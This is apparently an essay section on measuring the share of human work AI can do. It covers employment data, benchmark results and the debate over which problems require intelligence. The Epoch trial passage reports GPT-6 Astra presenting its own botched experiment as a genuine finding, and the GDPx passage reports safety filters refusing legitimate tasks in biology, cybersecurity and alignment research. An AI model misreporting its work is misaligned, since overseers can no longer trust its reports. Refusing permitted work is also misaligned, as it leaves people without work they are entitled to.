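All these dates may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it. Forecasters with strong records on geopolitical events did worse. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Underestimating progress over 18 months doesn't prove that someone is underestimating it over 25 years, but it is a reason not to treat 2047 or 2050 as an upper limit.

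Workers' forecasts for their own jobs vary even more. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 5 per cent of American workers expect AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030. More than half of the staff at Anthropic, the AI company that ran the survey, expect the same of their own jobs. The staff may be better informed, overconfident about their own product, or in jobs that suit AI better, and the figures can't distinguish between these explanations. The public is not pessimistic about AI in general, as 39 per cent of American adults expect it to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, a far larger share than the workers who expect it to be able to do most of their own work.

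### Employment since ChatGPT

Employment statistics don't rely on anyone's imagination, but findings published in 2026, mostly about young workers, are mixed on whether people are losing jobs to AI. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement* found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, though total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reported that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure.

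The French pattern is what one would expect if firms used AI to avoid replacing people who left, since hiring falls well before headcount does. But one would also expect it if firms in those occupations became cautious for some other reason, and the Canadian result makes that explanation hard to dismiss. A 19 per cent gap between two groups of young workers also doesn't mean that machines can do 19 per cent of the jobs, or of the work.

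Studies like these depend partly on expert ratings, because they need some measure of exposure to decide which occupations to compare. If the raters misjudged what AI can do in an occupation, economists will look for AI's effects in the wrong occupations.

### Why employment and capability come apart

The number of people employed in an occupation depends on how much work customers want, how much of it machines do, and how much each person gets done:

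$$L = \frac{D\,(1 - m)}{y}$$

Here $L$ is the number of workers, $D$ is the amount of work customers want done, $m$ is the share that machines do, and $y$ is the amount each worker does. Suppose a courier company has 10,000 deliveries a day and each dispatcher handles 100, so it employs 100 dispatchers. If machines take over 30 per cent of the deliveries, the company needs only 70 dispatchers. But if the savings make delivery so cheap that orders rise to about 14,300 a day, it needs 100 again, even though machines still handle 30 per cent of the deliveries.

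Suppose that the company never buys a machine and a recession cuts its deliveries to 7,000. It also ends up with 70 dispatchers. Someone who saw only the payroll might blame machines for the job losses in the recession and overlook the machines in the boom. Offshoring, higher interest rates or the end of a hiring spree could mislead them in the same way. Comparing exposed occupations with others removes the effect of causes that hit both equally, but a slump in software spending would hurt programmers much more than roofers.

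Even $m$ is only the share of work that machines do, which can be far below the share they could do. Cost is one reason. Frey and Osborne cite evidence that eighteenth-century cotton producers at first mechanised only in Britain, where wages were much higher relative to the price of machinery. The same machines would have worked elsewhere. Law and politics can also delay adoption. In 2013 Frey and Osborne noted that California and Nevada were still changing their laws to allow driverless cars, and that the British government had scrapped a £12.7 billion system of electronic patient records in 2011 after doctors resisted it. Liability has a similar effect, because a hospital that would have to pay for a machine's mistakes may prefer a human nurse even if the machine makes fewer of them.

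Adoption is uneven even among people who already use AI. Among American adults who use it at work, 26 per cent told Sacher and colleagues that a task takes them a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59 per cent of Anthropic's staff. Differences in their tasks surely explain some of this gap, but people also need time to learn what a tool is good for and to rearrange their work around it. New tasks, including checking the AI's work, can take up the time they save.

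Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects such delays to continue. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he thinks jobs will change radically. Many economists seem to agree. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) describes a study whose participants included 69 leading economists and 52 specialists in AI industry and policy. The experts expected that if AI came to surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the share of American adults in the labour force would fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the decline. If they are right, machines could score highly on the employment test while most of today's workers still had jobs, though perhaps different ones.

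### What a measurer could use

Expert ratings are most useful for deciding which jobs to test. Where nearly all the raters agree that a machine can't do a job, as with the OECD's more intricate manual tasks in 2022, a measurer might check a few cases and spend most of the money on jobs the raters disagree about. Ratings by workers who have seen the machine's output deserve more trust than ratings based on a written description. Both kinds need to be repeated with each new generation of models. A measurer should also ask about tasks and jobs separately, because the answers can differ widely.

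Employment data can establish a minimum for the fraction. If a firm has handed a whole job to machines and its customers accept the result, machines can do that job, whatever the experts predicted. Total employment figures don't show where this has happened, so a measurer would need records of which work machines do without help, like those California collects on driverless taxis. Such records can't establish a maximum, because a job that still employs a million people may be too hard for machines, or people may just be cheaper.

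## How do machines score when given real work?

Since 2025, several groups have given machines work that people are paid to do and judged the results. These trials are the closest anyone has come to running Nilsson's employment test, but their scores differ widely. In November 2026, the best model completed 41 per cent of a set of freelance projects well enough for a client to accept them. In the same month, no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

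### Tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to cover a wide range of office work. The researchers took the nine industries that contribute most to American gross domestic product and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. The tasks take a professional about seven hours each on average.

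*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes some of the tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a possible client, using a price list and international health standards found online. In another, a supervisor at a firm of private investigators has to turn two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. The machine gets written instructions and any files it needs, and returns a finished document.

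A professional also does each task. Experts compare the two results without knowing which is the machine's, then choose the better one or call a tie. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the machine wins or ties. When OpenAI released the test, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored just under 50 per cent. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent, with 60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties.

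The judges said only which piece of work they preferred, so the 74 per cent score doesn't show how much of GPT-5.2 Pro's work an employer would accept. A quote that loses may be usable, and one that wins may still contain a mistake that drives away a customer. The score is still impressive, because a second professional exactly as good as the first would score only 57 per cent if the judges again called 14 per cent of the comparisons a tie. The two professionals would share the remaining 86 per cent equally, so the second would win 43 per cent and tie 14.

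Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how much the judges thought like paying customers and how much they relied on appearances. They also found that about 5 per cent of the tasks have become easier with time. One, for example, requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if it were still in the future, and a machine with web access can now look up what happened.

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a cheaper version of GDPval, in which a language model compares the work of different models. This version is useful for ranking new models, but it can't show how close they are to human performance because it leaves out the professionals' work.

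### Projects that people had already sold

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) measure how often work is accepted instead of how often it is preferred. To build the test, they hired 358 experienced freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought examples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They collected 550 projects, discarded more than half, and added a few dozen from other sources. The final set has 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

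Each project consists of a written brief, the files the freelancer worked from, and the finished work. One brief is for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five short animations, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Another is for an arrangement of the song "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments, which took 30. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, but the median was 11.5 hours and $200 because a few projects were very large.

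Trained human evaluators compare the machine's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the work they ordered. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried giving the evaluators a detailed checklist for each project, but found a design could satisfy the checklist and still look unprofessional.

This standard is close to Nilsson's "acceptably", though probably a little stricter. To pass, the machine's work must meet the brief as well as the freelancer's did. The evaluators' scale has no category for slightly worse work that a client in a hurry would still accept. Even a second competent freelancer would probably score below 100 per cent, since some of their work would be worse than the first freelancer's.

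At launch, machines failed 97.5 per cent of the projects. The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94 per cent of the time, but two evaluators who each passed 2.5 per cent of the projects at random would agree about 95 per cent of the time. The agreement rate was therefore weak evidence that evaluators could recognise the rare successes.

According to *Beyond the Hype*, a United Nations University article, the agent Manus had the best launch score, 2.5 per cent, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 2.1 per cent and GPT-5 at 1.7 per cent. On 240 projects, those percentages correspond to six, five and four successes, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

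### From six projects to nearly a hundred

The best automation rate has risen very quickly since then.

| Date | Best model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---:|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, gives it as 16.1 per cent, a difference of about one project. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the November figure from the comparisons Anthropic published with Fable 5.2. The models closest to Fable 5.2 were Claude Opus 5.5, at 21.3 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 20.8 per cent.

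Hinchcliffe calculates that the best score has doubled roughly every three months but warns against extending the trend. One more doubling would bring it to 83 per cent, and a second would take it past 100. The sample of projects is also fairly small. If it were a random sample of similar freelance work, the true rate for Fable 5.2 could be about six percentage points higher or lower.

Part of the rise in scores comes from giving the models more time, better tools and feedback. Brand and Burnham report that in the first tests the models had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving them up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when needed, and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. It had also added a second AI agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would, so that the first agent could revise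 it.

The improvements in the models probably matter more. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 per cent, even though the testers had already extended the time limit and installed more software. In the mid-2026 tests, which included the critic, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 and Fable 5 scored 15.8. This comparison isn't perfectly fair, because Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others had $50.

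Once failed attempts are counted, those budgets are large compared with what freelancers charge. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every attempt, each accepted project would have cost about $950, while the average freelancer charged $633. Many attempts probably cost less, and a sensible client would stop using the model for work it usually gets wrong.

Mazeika and colleagues have a separate measure, which they call autoflation, for how much machines could reduce the cost of all the projects together:

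$$1 - \frac{\sum_i \min(h_i, c_i)}{\sum_i h_i}$$

Here $h_i$ is what the freelancer charged for project $i$, and $c_i$ is the lowest cost at which a machine completed it. If no machine succeeded, $c_i$ is infinite and the project keeps the freelancer's price. Suppose there are two projects, priced at $200 and $1,000, and a machine can do only the smaller one, for $50. The automation rate is 50 per cent, but the total cost falls from $1,200 to $1,050, so autoflation is only 12.5 per cent. The measure leaves out the cost of the failed attempt at the larger project and of checking which attempt failed.

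People still have to check the machines' work because it is difficult to judge. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it accepted about 3 per cent of earlier models' work, as human evaluators had. But it accepted far too many of the newer models' projects, including 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's, almost three times the human figure, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the human figure. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

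One architecture project shows how a judge can be misled. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D file to see this. Fable 5 did better on the same project and on a ring design, where its work looked good at first, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety thought neither was fit to deliver.

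### Eleven tasks at one employer

Epoch AI has run a smaller but more realistic trial, using work from its own office. It began with one researcher, Anson Ho, who tried to get the best AI agents to do his job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes his method of picking tasks that people do regularly, seeing how well AI does them, and repeating the exercise as AI improves. The agents failed every task, though he expected this to change by the end of the decade.

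The Epoch Automation Reports extend his method to other staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the group gave six models 11 tasks in October 2026. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research project design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

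Epoch graded the results against a rubric listing what it would expect from an employee's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the items on average. They call this a failure because a person would have to reject or revise the work on every task. They would hand a task over to a machine only when the machine scored 100 per cent on it.

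The items the models met may also have been the easy ones, so a score of 65 per cent does not mean they were 65 per cent of the way to automating the work. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

GPT-6 Astra made a more worrying mistake when it ran a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set such a low limit on how much text they could produce that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the conclusion would have believed something false, and fixing the report would have meant checking how GPT-6 Astra had run the experiment.

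Fable 5.1 failed more visibly at graphic design. Epoch gave it many examples of the group's style, but it put so much information in its chart that readers would have struggled to find the point. The human designer's chart was simple and clear. Models generally did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or learning a style from examples.

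Hong and colleagues removed one of Epoch's tasks, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing it is sensible if the aim is to find out what machines still can't do, but it makes the score less useful for tracking progress. Assuming all tasks count equally, keeping the chart task with a score of 100 would have raised the average from 65 per cent to about 68, and the models would have passed one task in 12 instead of none in 11.

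Eleven tasks are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample of Epoch's work, a machine that could do almost a quarter of that work would fail all 11 about one time in twenty.

Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on its index of general AI capabilities. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard.

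### Time horizons

The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the longest horizon had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software, so the results cover only a small part of human work.

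A model's time horizon may not predict how well it does other jobs. The best model completed 41 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Half of those projects took a freelancer less than 11.5 hours, so a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete more than half of them.

The Center for AI Safety found a more basic problem with time horizons, which are based on the assumption that the longer a task takes people, the harder it is for machines. Models did no worse on freelance projects that had taken people longer. They could finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music that a skilled person could write down quickly.

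### The dispute over sampling

In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released a rival test called GDPx. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP or by O*NET category, as GDPval and similar tests do. AI affects some fields far more than others, and in many jobs the best model isn't worth its price. They think tests meant to track the best models should cover the fields where those models could matter most.

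GDPx leaves out whole industries, such as government and real estate. Its 206 tasks, which SemiAnalysis made with 14 specialised data companies, come from 11 fields that include chip design, biology, finance, law and the improvement of AI itself. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12 per cent. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3 per cent, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4 per cent.

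Some of the failures are refusals. Anthropic and OpenAI use safety filters that block certain requests in biology, cybersecurity and research on AI alignment. Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. They think either ranking is defensible. A refusal should count as a failure if the employment test is meant to measure what an employer could get done with the product, but it is weak evidence of whether the underlying model could do the work.

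GDPx is good for comparing the strongest models, since a test on which they all score above 90 per cent would not separate them. But Nilsson wanted to know what fraction of all jobs machines can do, and leaving out the jobs where a better model makes little difference would distort that fraction. Some of those jobs may be so easy that cheap models can already do them, while others may consist mostly of work that no language model can do. The 19.3 per cent could therefore be too low or too high as an estimate for office work in general.

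GDPval's sample isn't neutral either. Its 44 occupations are only about 5 per cent of the titles in the official American survey, and an industry can contribute a lot to GDP while employing few people. Mazeika and colleagues also decided against the O*NET categories, in their case because they found that O*NET suited long-term occupations better than freelance work. They used Upwork's list instead.

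The sample also depends on how easily people can grade the work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, projects that required dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also excluded back-end programming, which produces the parts of software that users don't see, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it in a web browser. Excluding back-end programming probably lowers the automation rate, since machines are good at programming, while excluding projects that involve other people probably raises it.

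Brand and Burnham conclude that the Remote Labor Index and GDPval "don't live up to their names", because remote labour and GDP each include much more than the tests cover.

### Why the scores disagree

The table below shows how these tests differ in what counts as success. It includes APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor with tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers.

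| Test | Source of the work | What counts as success | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Tasks written by professionals in 44 occupations | Experts prefer the machine's work or call a tie | Just under 50% (September 2025), 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly past freelance projects | A reasonable client would accept the work | 2.5% (October 2025), 41.3% (November 2026) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Epoch's own work | The work meets every item on a rubric | 65% of items on average, no tasks passed (October 2026); no model met the standard (November 2026) |
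| APEX-Agents | Tasks written by bankers, consultants and lawyers | An AI judge checks the answer against a rubric | 30% (February 2026) |
| GDPx | Tasks from 11 fields chosen for their importance to the best models | Depends on the field; all or nothing in law and finance | 12% at launch, 19.3% (both November 2026) |

Suppose a machine writes ten bids for courier contracts. Each bid is clear and persuasive but gets the price wrong, so it meets nine of the ten items on a rubric and scores 90 per cent. If the judges don't notice the error, they may prefer the machine's bids to a person's in most comparisons of the kind GDPval uses. A courier firm that noticed it would accept none of the bids, so the automation rate would be zero.

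The same example helps to explain how Epoch's models could average 65 per cent and pass no tasks. If a rubric had ten items and a model had an independent 65 per cent chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only about 1 per cent of the time. It would need about a 93 per cent chance on each item to pass half its tasks.

The amount of context also matters. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the machine gets the information it needs and little else. That is fairly realistic for a freelancer, who often works from a brief and a folder of files, but much less realistic for an employee. APEX-Agents gives the machine a cluttered file system with duplicates, half-finished work and documents from unrelated projects. Epoch gave models the background information a new employee would have, and they had to work out what mattered.

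The gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index seems to depend more on the kind of work than on its length. GDPval mostly requires documents, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects often require images, animation, sound or 3D models, which machines are worse at producing. The freelance projects do take people longer, at 29 hours on average against seven for GDPval tasks, but models do no worse on the longer projects. APEX-Agents tasks take only about two hours, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30 per cent, far below GDPval's, partly because its creators had used language models to make the tasks harder.

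None of the three tests that Brand and Burnham reviewed lets the machine ask questions or respond to feedback. In ordinary work, a good freelancer might ask what an animation is for before starting, and a client might ask for a different colour after seeing a first draft. A machine that fails at the first attempt might succeed after one round of comments, so the tests may understate what it can do. But the tests' briefs are also unusually complete, and a machine might do worse with a client who doesn't yet know what they want.

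### How many whole jobs?

None of these trials shows that a machine can do a whole job, so the share of jobs they show to be automated is zero. The true share may well be higher, but someone would have to test whole jobs to find out.

A machine could win every GDPval comparison in an occupation and still be unable to do the job, because the job also includes work that GDPval doesn't test. An account manager, for example, has to keep clients happy as well as prepare quotes. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. But he says this excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

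The Remote Labor Index comes closer because clients do hire freelancers for single projects. However, freelancers also have to find clients, agree on what to do, and deal with people who change their minds. An automation rate of 41.3 per cent means that a machine could complete about two in five of the projects in this set, which does not imply that it could replace two in five freelancers or do two in five remote jobs.

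The results for each category of work would be more informative than the overall rate. If the 23 categories were equal in size, a machine could reach about 41 per cent by completing every project in nine or ten categories and none in the rest, or by completing about 41 per cent of the projects in every category. With an acceptability threshold of 80 per cent, it would pass nine or ten categories in the first case and none in the second. The Center for AI Safety's examples of what models do easily and what they can't do suggest that the real results are uneven, so machines may be close to the threshold for some kinds of freelance work.

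Brand and Burnham expect that even AI with very high scores on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents would change jobs more than eliminate them. Workers would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers have begun to do. In one small example, Epoch partly automated its chart-making and still employs people to do research and design. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* treats whether AI can move from narrow tasks to messier, open-ended jobs as an open question.

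A newer test, ORGWorld, is closer to holding a job. Machines must get through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change, and follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 per cent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 per cent, while 13 of the 18 models tested completed less than 20 per cent. If each day's result were independent, Fable 5.2 would have about a 16 per cent chance of getting through a five-day week without a failure. An employer would also need to know how often people fail the same test.

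## Which problems require intelligence?

Under the capability definition, AI means building machines that solve the problems that require intelligence. Wang's main objection is that someone then has to say which problems those are. A client who accepts a machine-made animation has no reason to ask whether making it took intelligence, but the definition depends on the answer. Wang quotes Nilsson's employment test and Cohen's list of challenge problems, grants that both have practical value, and asks why these problems need intelligence when others don't.

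A test can easily produce a meaningless score if its designers don't know which problems require intelligence. For example, on a list of a thousand kinds of arithmetic, machines would have reached 100 per cent decades ago. Wang reviews the usual ways of choosing the problems and thinks they all fail.

### Every problem, to some degree

Wang argues that if solving any problem takes some intelligence, and some problems take more than others, then AI is another name for automation and nobody needs the new term. He quotes Hayes and Ford as an example of the view that every problem requires intelligence. They asked which parts of computer science belong to AI and answered "all of them".

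The quotation is a little unfair, because Hayes and Ford were writing about methods. They argued that a program can use any technique to do something intelligent, so AI researchers should not rule any out. In machine translation, some researchers represented the meaning of sentences explicitly and others applied statistics to large collections of text, which people described as a battle between AI and non-AI methods. Hayes and Ford thought this distinction made no scientific sense. The success of language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, suggests they were right. But one can agree with them about methods and still think that some problems need no intelligence.

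Wang's objection is also weaker if intelligence comes in degrees, as he believes. A temperature scale is useful even though everything has a temperature. But nobody has a comparable way to measure intelligence. The formula for the fraction of jobs could in principle weight each job by the amount of intelligence it requires, but people weight jobs by the number of workers or by wages, which measure other things.

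### Only what machines can't do

Another common answer is that AI means getting computers to solve problems that only the human mind can solve. Let $H$ be the set of problems people can solve and $M_t$ the set machines can solve at time $t$. The problems that require intelligence at that time are then

$$I_t = H \setminus M_t$$

which means everything in $H$ that is not in $M_t$. No problem can be in both $I_t$ and $M_t$, so machines never solve a problem that requires intelligence, however good they get. Suppose people can solve ten problems, and machines could solve four of them in 2005 and nine in 2026. Six problems required intelligence in 2005 and one does now, and the machines' score is zero in both years.

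This is an extreme form of the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling a problem a matter of intelligence once a machine has solved it. People usually sum it up as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" and credit Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who worked at Xerox's PARC laboratory. Douglas Hofstadter helped spread that wording in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in 1979. Tesler dates the remark to about 1970 in *CV*, a list of his own sayings, and corrects the wording to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

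Tesler may not have been first. Rapaport (2020) points out in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that Bertram Raphael, another computer scientist, had described AI as a collective name for the problems people don't yet know how to solve properly by computer. Raphael's remark was in print by 1971, and the date of Tesler's is only approximate. Turing had noticed the psychology behind the idea much earlier. In a 1948 report, which *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes, he wrote that we are little tempted to see intelligence in a thing if we can "explain and predict its behaviour". Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same machine is intelligent because only one of them knows how it works.

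Tesler's correction matters because the two wordings make different claims. The familiar one is a fairly harmless description of a research field, in which researchers work on unsolved problems and engineers take over the solved ones. Hayes and Ford mention that one of the first compilers, programs that translate a programming language into machine instructions, appeared at a meeting on intelligent machines. Hardly anyone would call a compiler AI today. Tesler's actual wording is about intelligence itself. He had in mind people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence and conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence, so no achievement could persuade them that a machine was intelligent.

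Opinions about which problems require intelligence can change, as they did with arithmetic. According to Hayes and Ford, Pascal's mechanical calculator astonished European academics in the seventeenth century because few people could do arithmetic, and even during the Second World War people took fast mental calculation as a sign of talent. In the Loebner competition, some judges mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-organised paragraphs full of information. Wang notes that businesses often use "intelligent" to mean little more than "better".

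People can reasonably stop treating a problem as a test of intelligence after a machine solves it. Before 1997, one could believe that beating the world chess champion would take something like a champion's mind. Deep Blue won without one, so later machine victories at chess were weaker evidence of intelligence. But it is a mistake to dismiss a problem merely because a machine has solved it, without examining how.

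A simple fix is to freeze the list at a chosen date. If it keeps the six problems that machines couldn't solve in 2005, machines that have since solved five of them score 83 per cent. But the choice of date then determines which problems count as requiring intelligence. For example, a list made before Pascal's calculator would rank long addition highly.

Marvin Minsky's 1968 definition of AI, which Rapaport quotes, avoids the shrinking list in another way. It defines AI as the attempt to build machines for tasks that "would require intelligence if done by men". A machine's success at a task doesn't change whether a person would need intelligence to do it. However, people need some intelligence to multiply large numbers, so a pocket calculator would count as AI. The definition also assumes that we already know which tasks require intelligence of people, which is close to what Wang was asking.

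### Whatever somebody will pay for

The employment test picks problems by whether people have jobs solving them. Wang objects that this selects problems for their practical value, which is different from intelligence. Comforting a frightened child takes the same understanding whether a nanny or a parent does it, but only the nanny does it as a job.

Wang is right that paid work and work requiring intelligence are different categories. Whether this weakens the employment test depends on what its score is meant to show. Four cases help separate the possibilities.

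### Sorting, chess, a conjecture and the dishes

If every problem requires some intelligence, all four of these do. The other standards divide them differently.

| Problem | Can machines do it? | Do people earn money by it? | Does the machine's method seem intelligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a list | Yes | Yes, as part of many office jobs | No |
| Winning at chess by search | Yes | A few do | To most people, no |
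| Proving the Unique Games Conjecture | Yes, since October 2026 | Yes, as part of research | Probably |
| Washing a restaurant's dishes | Partly | Yes | Not in an ordinary dishwashing machine |

A problem can be a fair test of a person's working memory even if we learn almost nothing from a program solving it. The ten-ability battery by Hendrycks and colleagues gives credit for putting a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order, because a person has to hold the words in mind while rearranging them. A simple sorting program can do this by comparing each word with the next, swapping them if they are in the wrong order, and going through the list again until no swaps are needed. Wang says most people wouldn't call such a program intelligent.

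No machine can play chess by examining every possible game. With about 30 legal moves in each position, looking six moves ahead, three for each side, gives $30^6$, or 729 million, sequences. Programs such as Deep Blue search as far as they can and then estimate how good the resulting positions are. Rapaport would call this a heuristic, which he defines as an algorithm for a different problem whose solution is good enough for the original one. The original problem is "Which move wins?" and the program instead solves "Which move leads to the best-looking position some way ahead?" Wang observes that people don't usually regard going through the possibilities one by one as intelligent, even when it works perfectly.

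Ptak (2011) quotes an early article on computers that compares machine chess to cycling in an Olympic footrace. A cyclist would win, so the rules forbid bicycles. The article predicted that a ban on mechanical aids in chess would be a sign of progress. A bicycle does cover the distance faster, which is enough for someone who needs to deliver a letter, but the cyclist's time isn't evidence of being a good runner. The comparison suggests that Deep Blue's victory likewise showed it could win at chess but isn't evidence that it was intelligent.

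A proof of a famous open conjecture is much harder to dismiss. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is about as hard as solving the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. OpenAI released an AI's proof of the conjecture on October 6, 2026. In *The Mathocalypse*, published that month, Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Trying every possible proof would have been hopeless, since even 100 steps with only ten options each would give $10^{100}$ candidates.

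Oddly, the conjecture was never among the problems that only the human mind could solve, because no human had solved it, and it was outside $H$ until the machine's proof appeared. A definition that compares machines only with what people can already do leaves out problems that machines solve first.

Whether washing dishes requires intelligence depends on how one describes the problem. A dishwashing machine cleans a rack of plates with hot water and detergent, and nobody thinks it is intelligent. A restaurant worker who washes dishes also has to scrape and stack the plates, find the knife at the bottom of a cloudy sink, throw out a cracked glass and notice that the cooks are about to run out of bowls. The machine does only the part of the job that engineers could separate from the rest. "Driving" and "bookkeeping" are ambiguous in the same way.

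### Moravec's paradox

Work that seems undemanding because nearly any adult could start it tomorrow, like the kitchen worker's job, can be hard for machines. *The Universal Robot*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, describes an early example. By 1965 programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year university students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and they often failed altogether, doing much worse than a six-month-old baby.

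Moravec's paradox is that tasks that seem to need a clever adult can be easier for machines than tasks a small child manages without effort. The usual explanation is evolutionary. Our ancestors had many millions of years to get good at seeing, balancing and grasping, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and the brain is poor at it. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 digits of pi after years of work, but went wrong after the 527th. A computer being tested in 1989 calculated more than a billion digits in a few months. We also tend not to notice the things our minds do well, so picking a cup out of a crowded sink doesn't feel like solving a problem.

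The evolutionary explanation is plausible, but it predicts only roughly what will be hard for machines. People recognise faces and follow speech effortlessly, and machines now do both well. The paradox has lasted longer for manual work in places not set up for robots.

Nilsson's list of 22 jobs includes some that seem to require intelligence, such as geographer and financial examiner, and some that don't seem to, such as dishwasher and hand packer. The Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* notes that some of the jobs require years of experience, while an average person could start others at once. But the length of the training reflects only what an adult who can already see, walk, grip and follow instructions still has to learn. Hand packers need little training because they learned most of the skills in childhood, and a machine has to acquire those skills too.

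Choosing problems by how clever they look would therefore have produced a bad list. In 1965 it might have contained theorem proving, calculus and checkers, and researchers would have thought they were nearly finished. Employers pay for some work that looks clever and much that doesn't, so a list of jobs avoids this bias. Choosing problems by their value can produce a better list than our intuitions about intelligence do, even if, as Wang says, value is the wrong reason for calling a problem a test of intelligence.

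Nilsson's 2008 lecture slides also treat automation and intelligence separately. They show the jobs under the question "Can they be automated?" and list activities that require intelligence on a separate slide. These activities include game playing, theorem proving, understanding language, expert judgement, and robots that perceive, plan and act. Nilsson then asked whether some combination of these skills would add up to human-level AI, and left the question open.

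### Does the method matter?

Sorting and chess suggest an obvious answer to Wang's question: no problem requires intelligence in itself, and what counts is how someone solves it. Wang agrees. He defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, which describes how a system works. People who call ordinary software too rigid to be intelligent seem to mean something similar.

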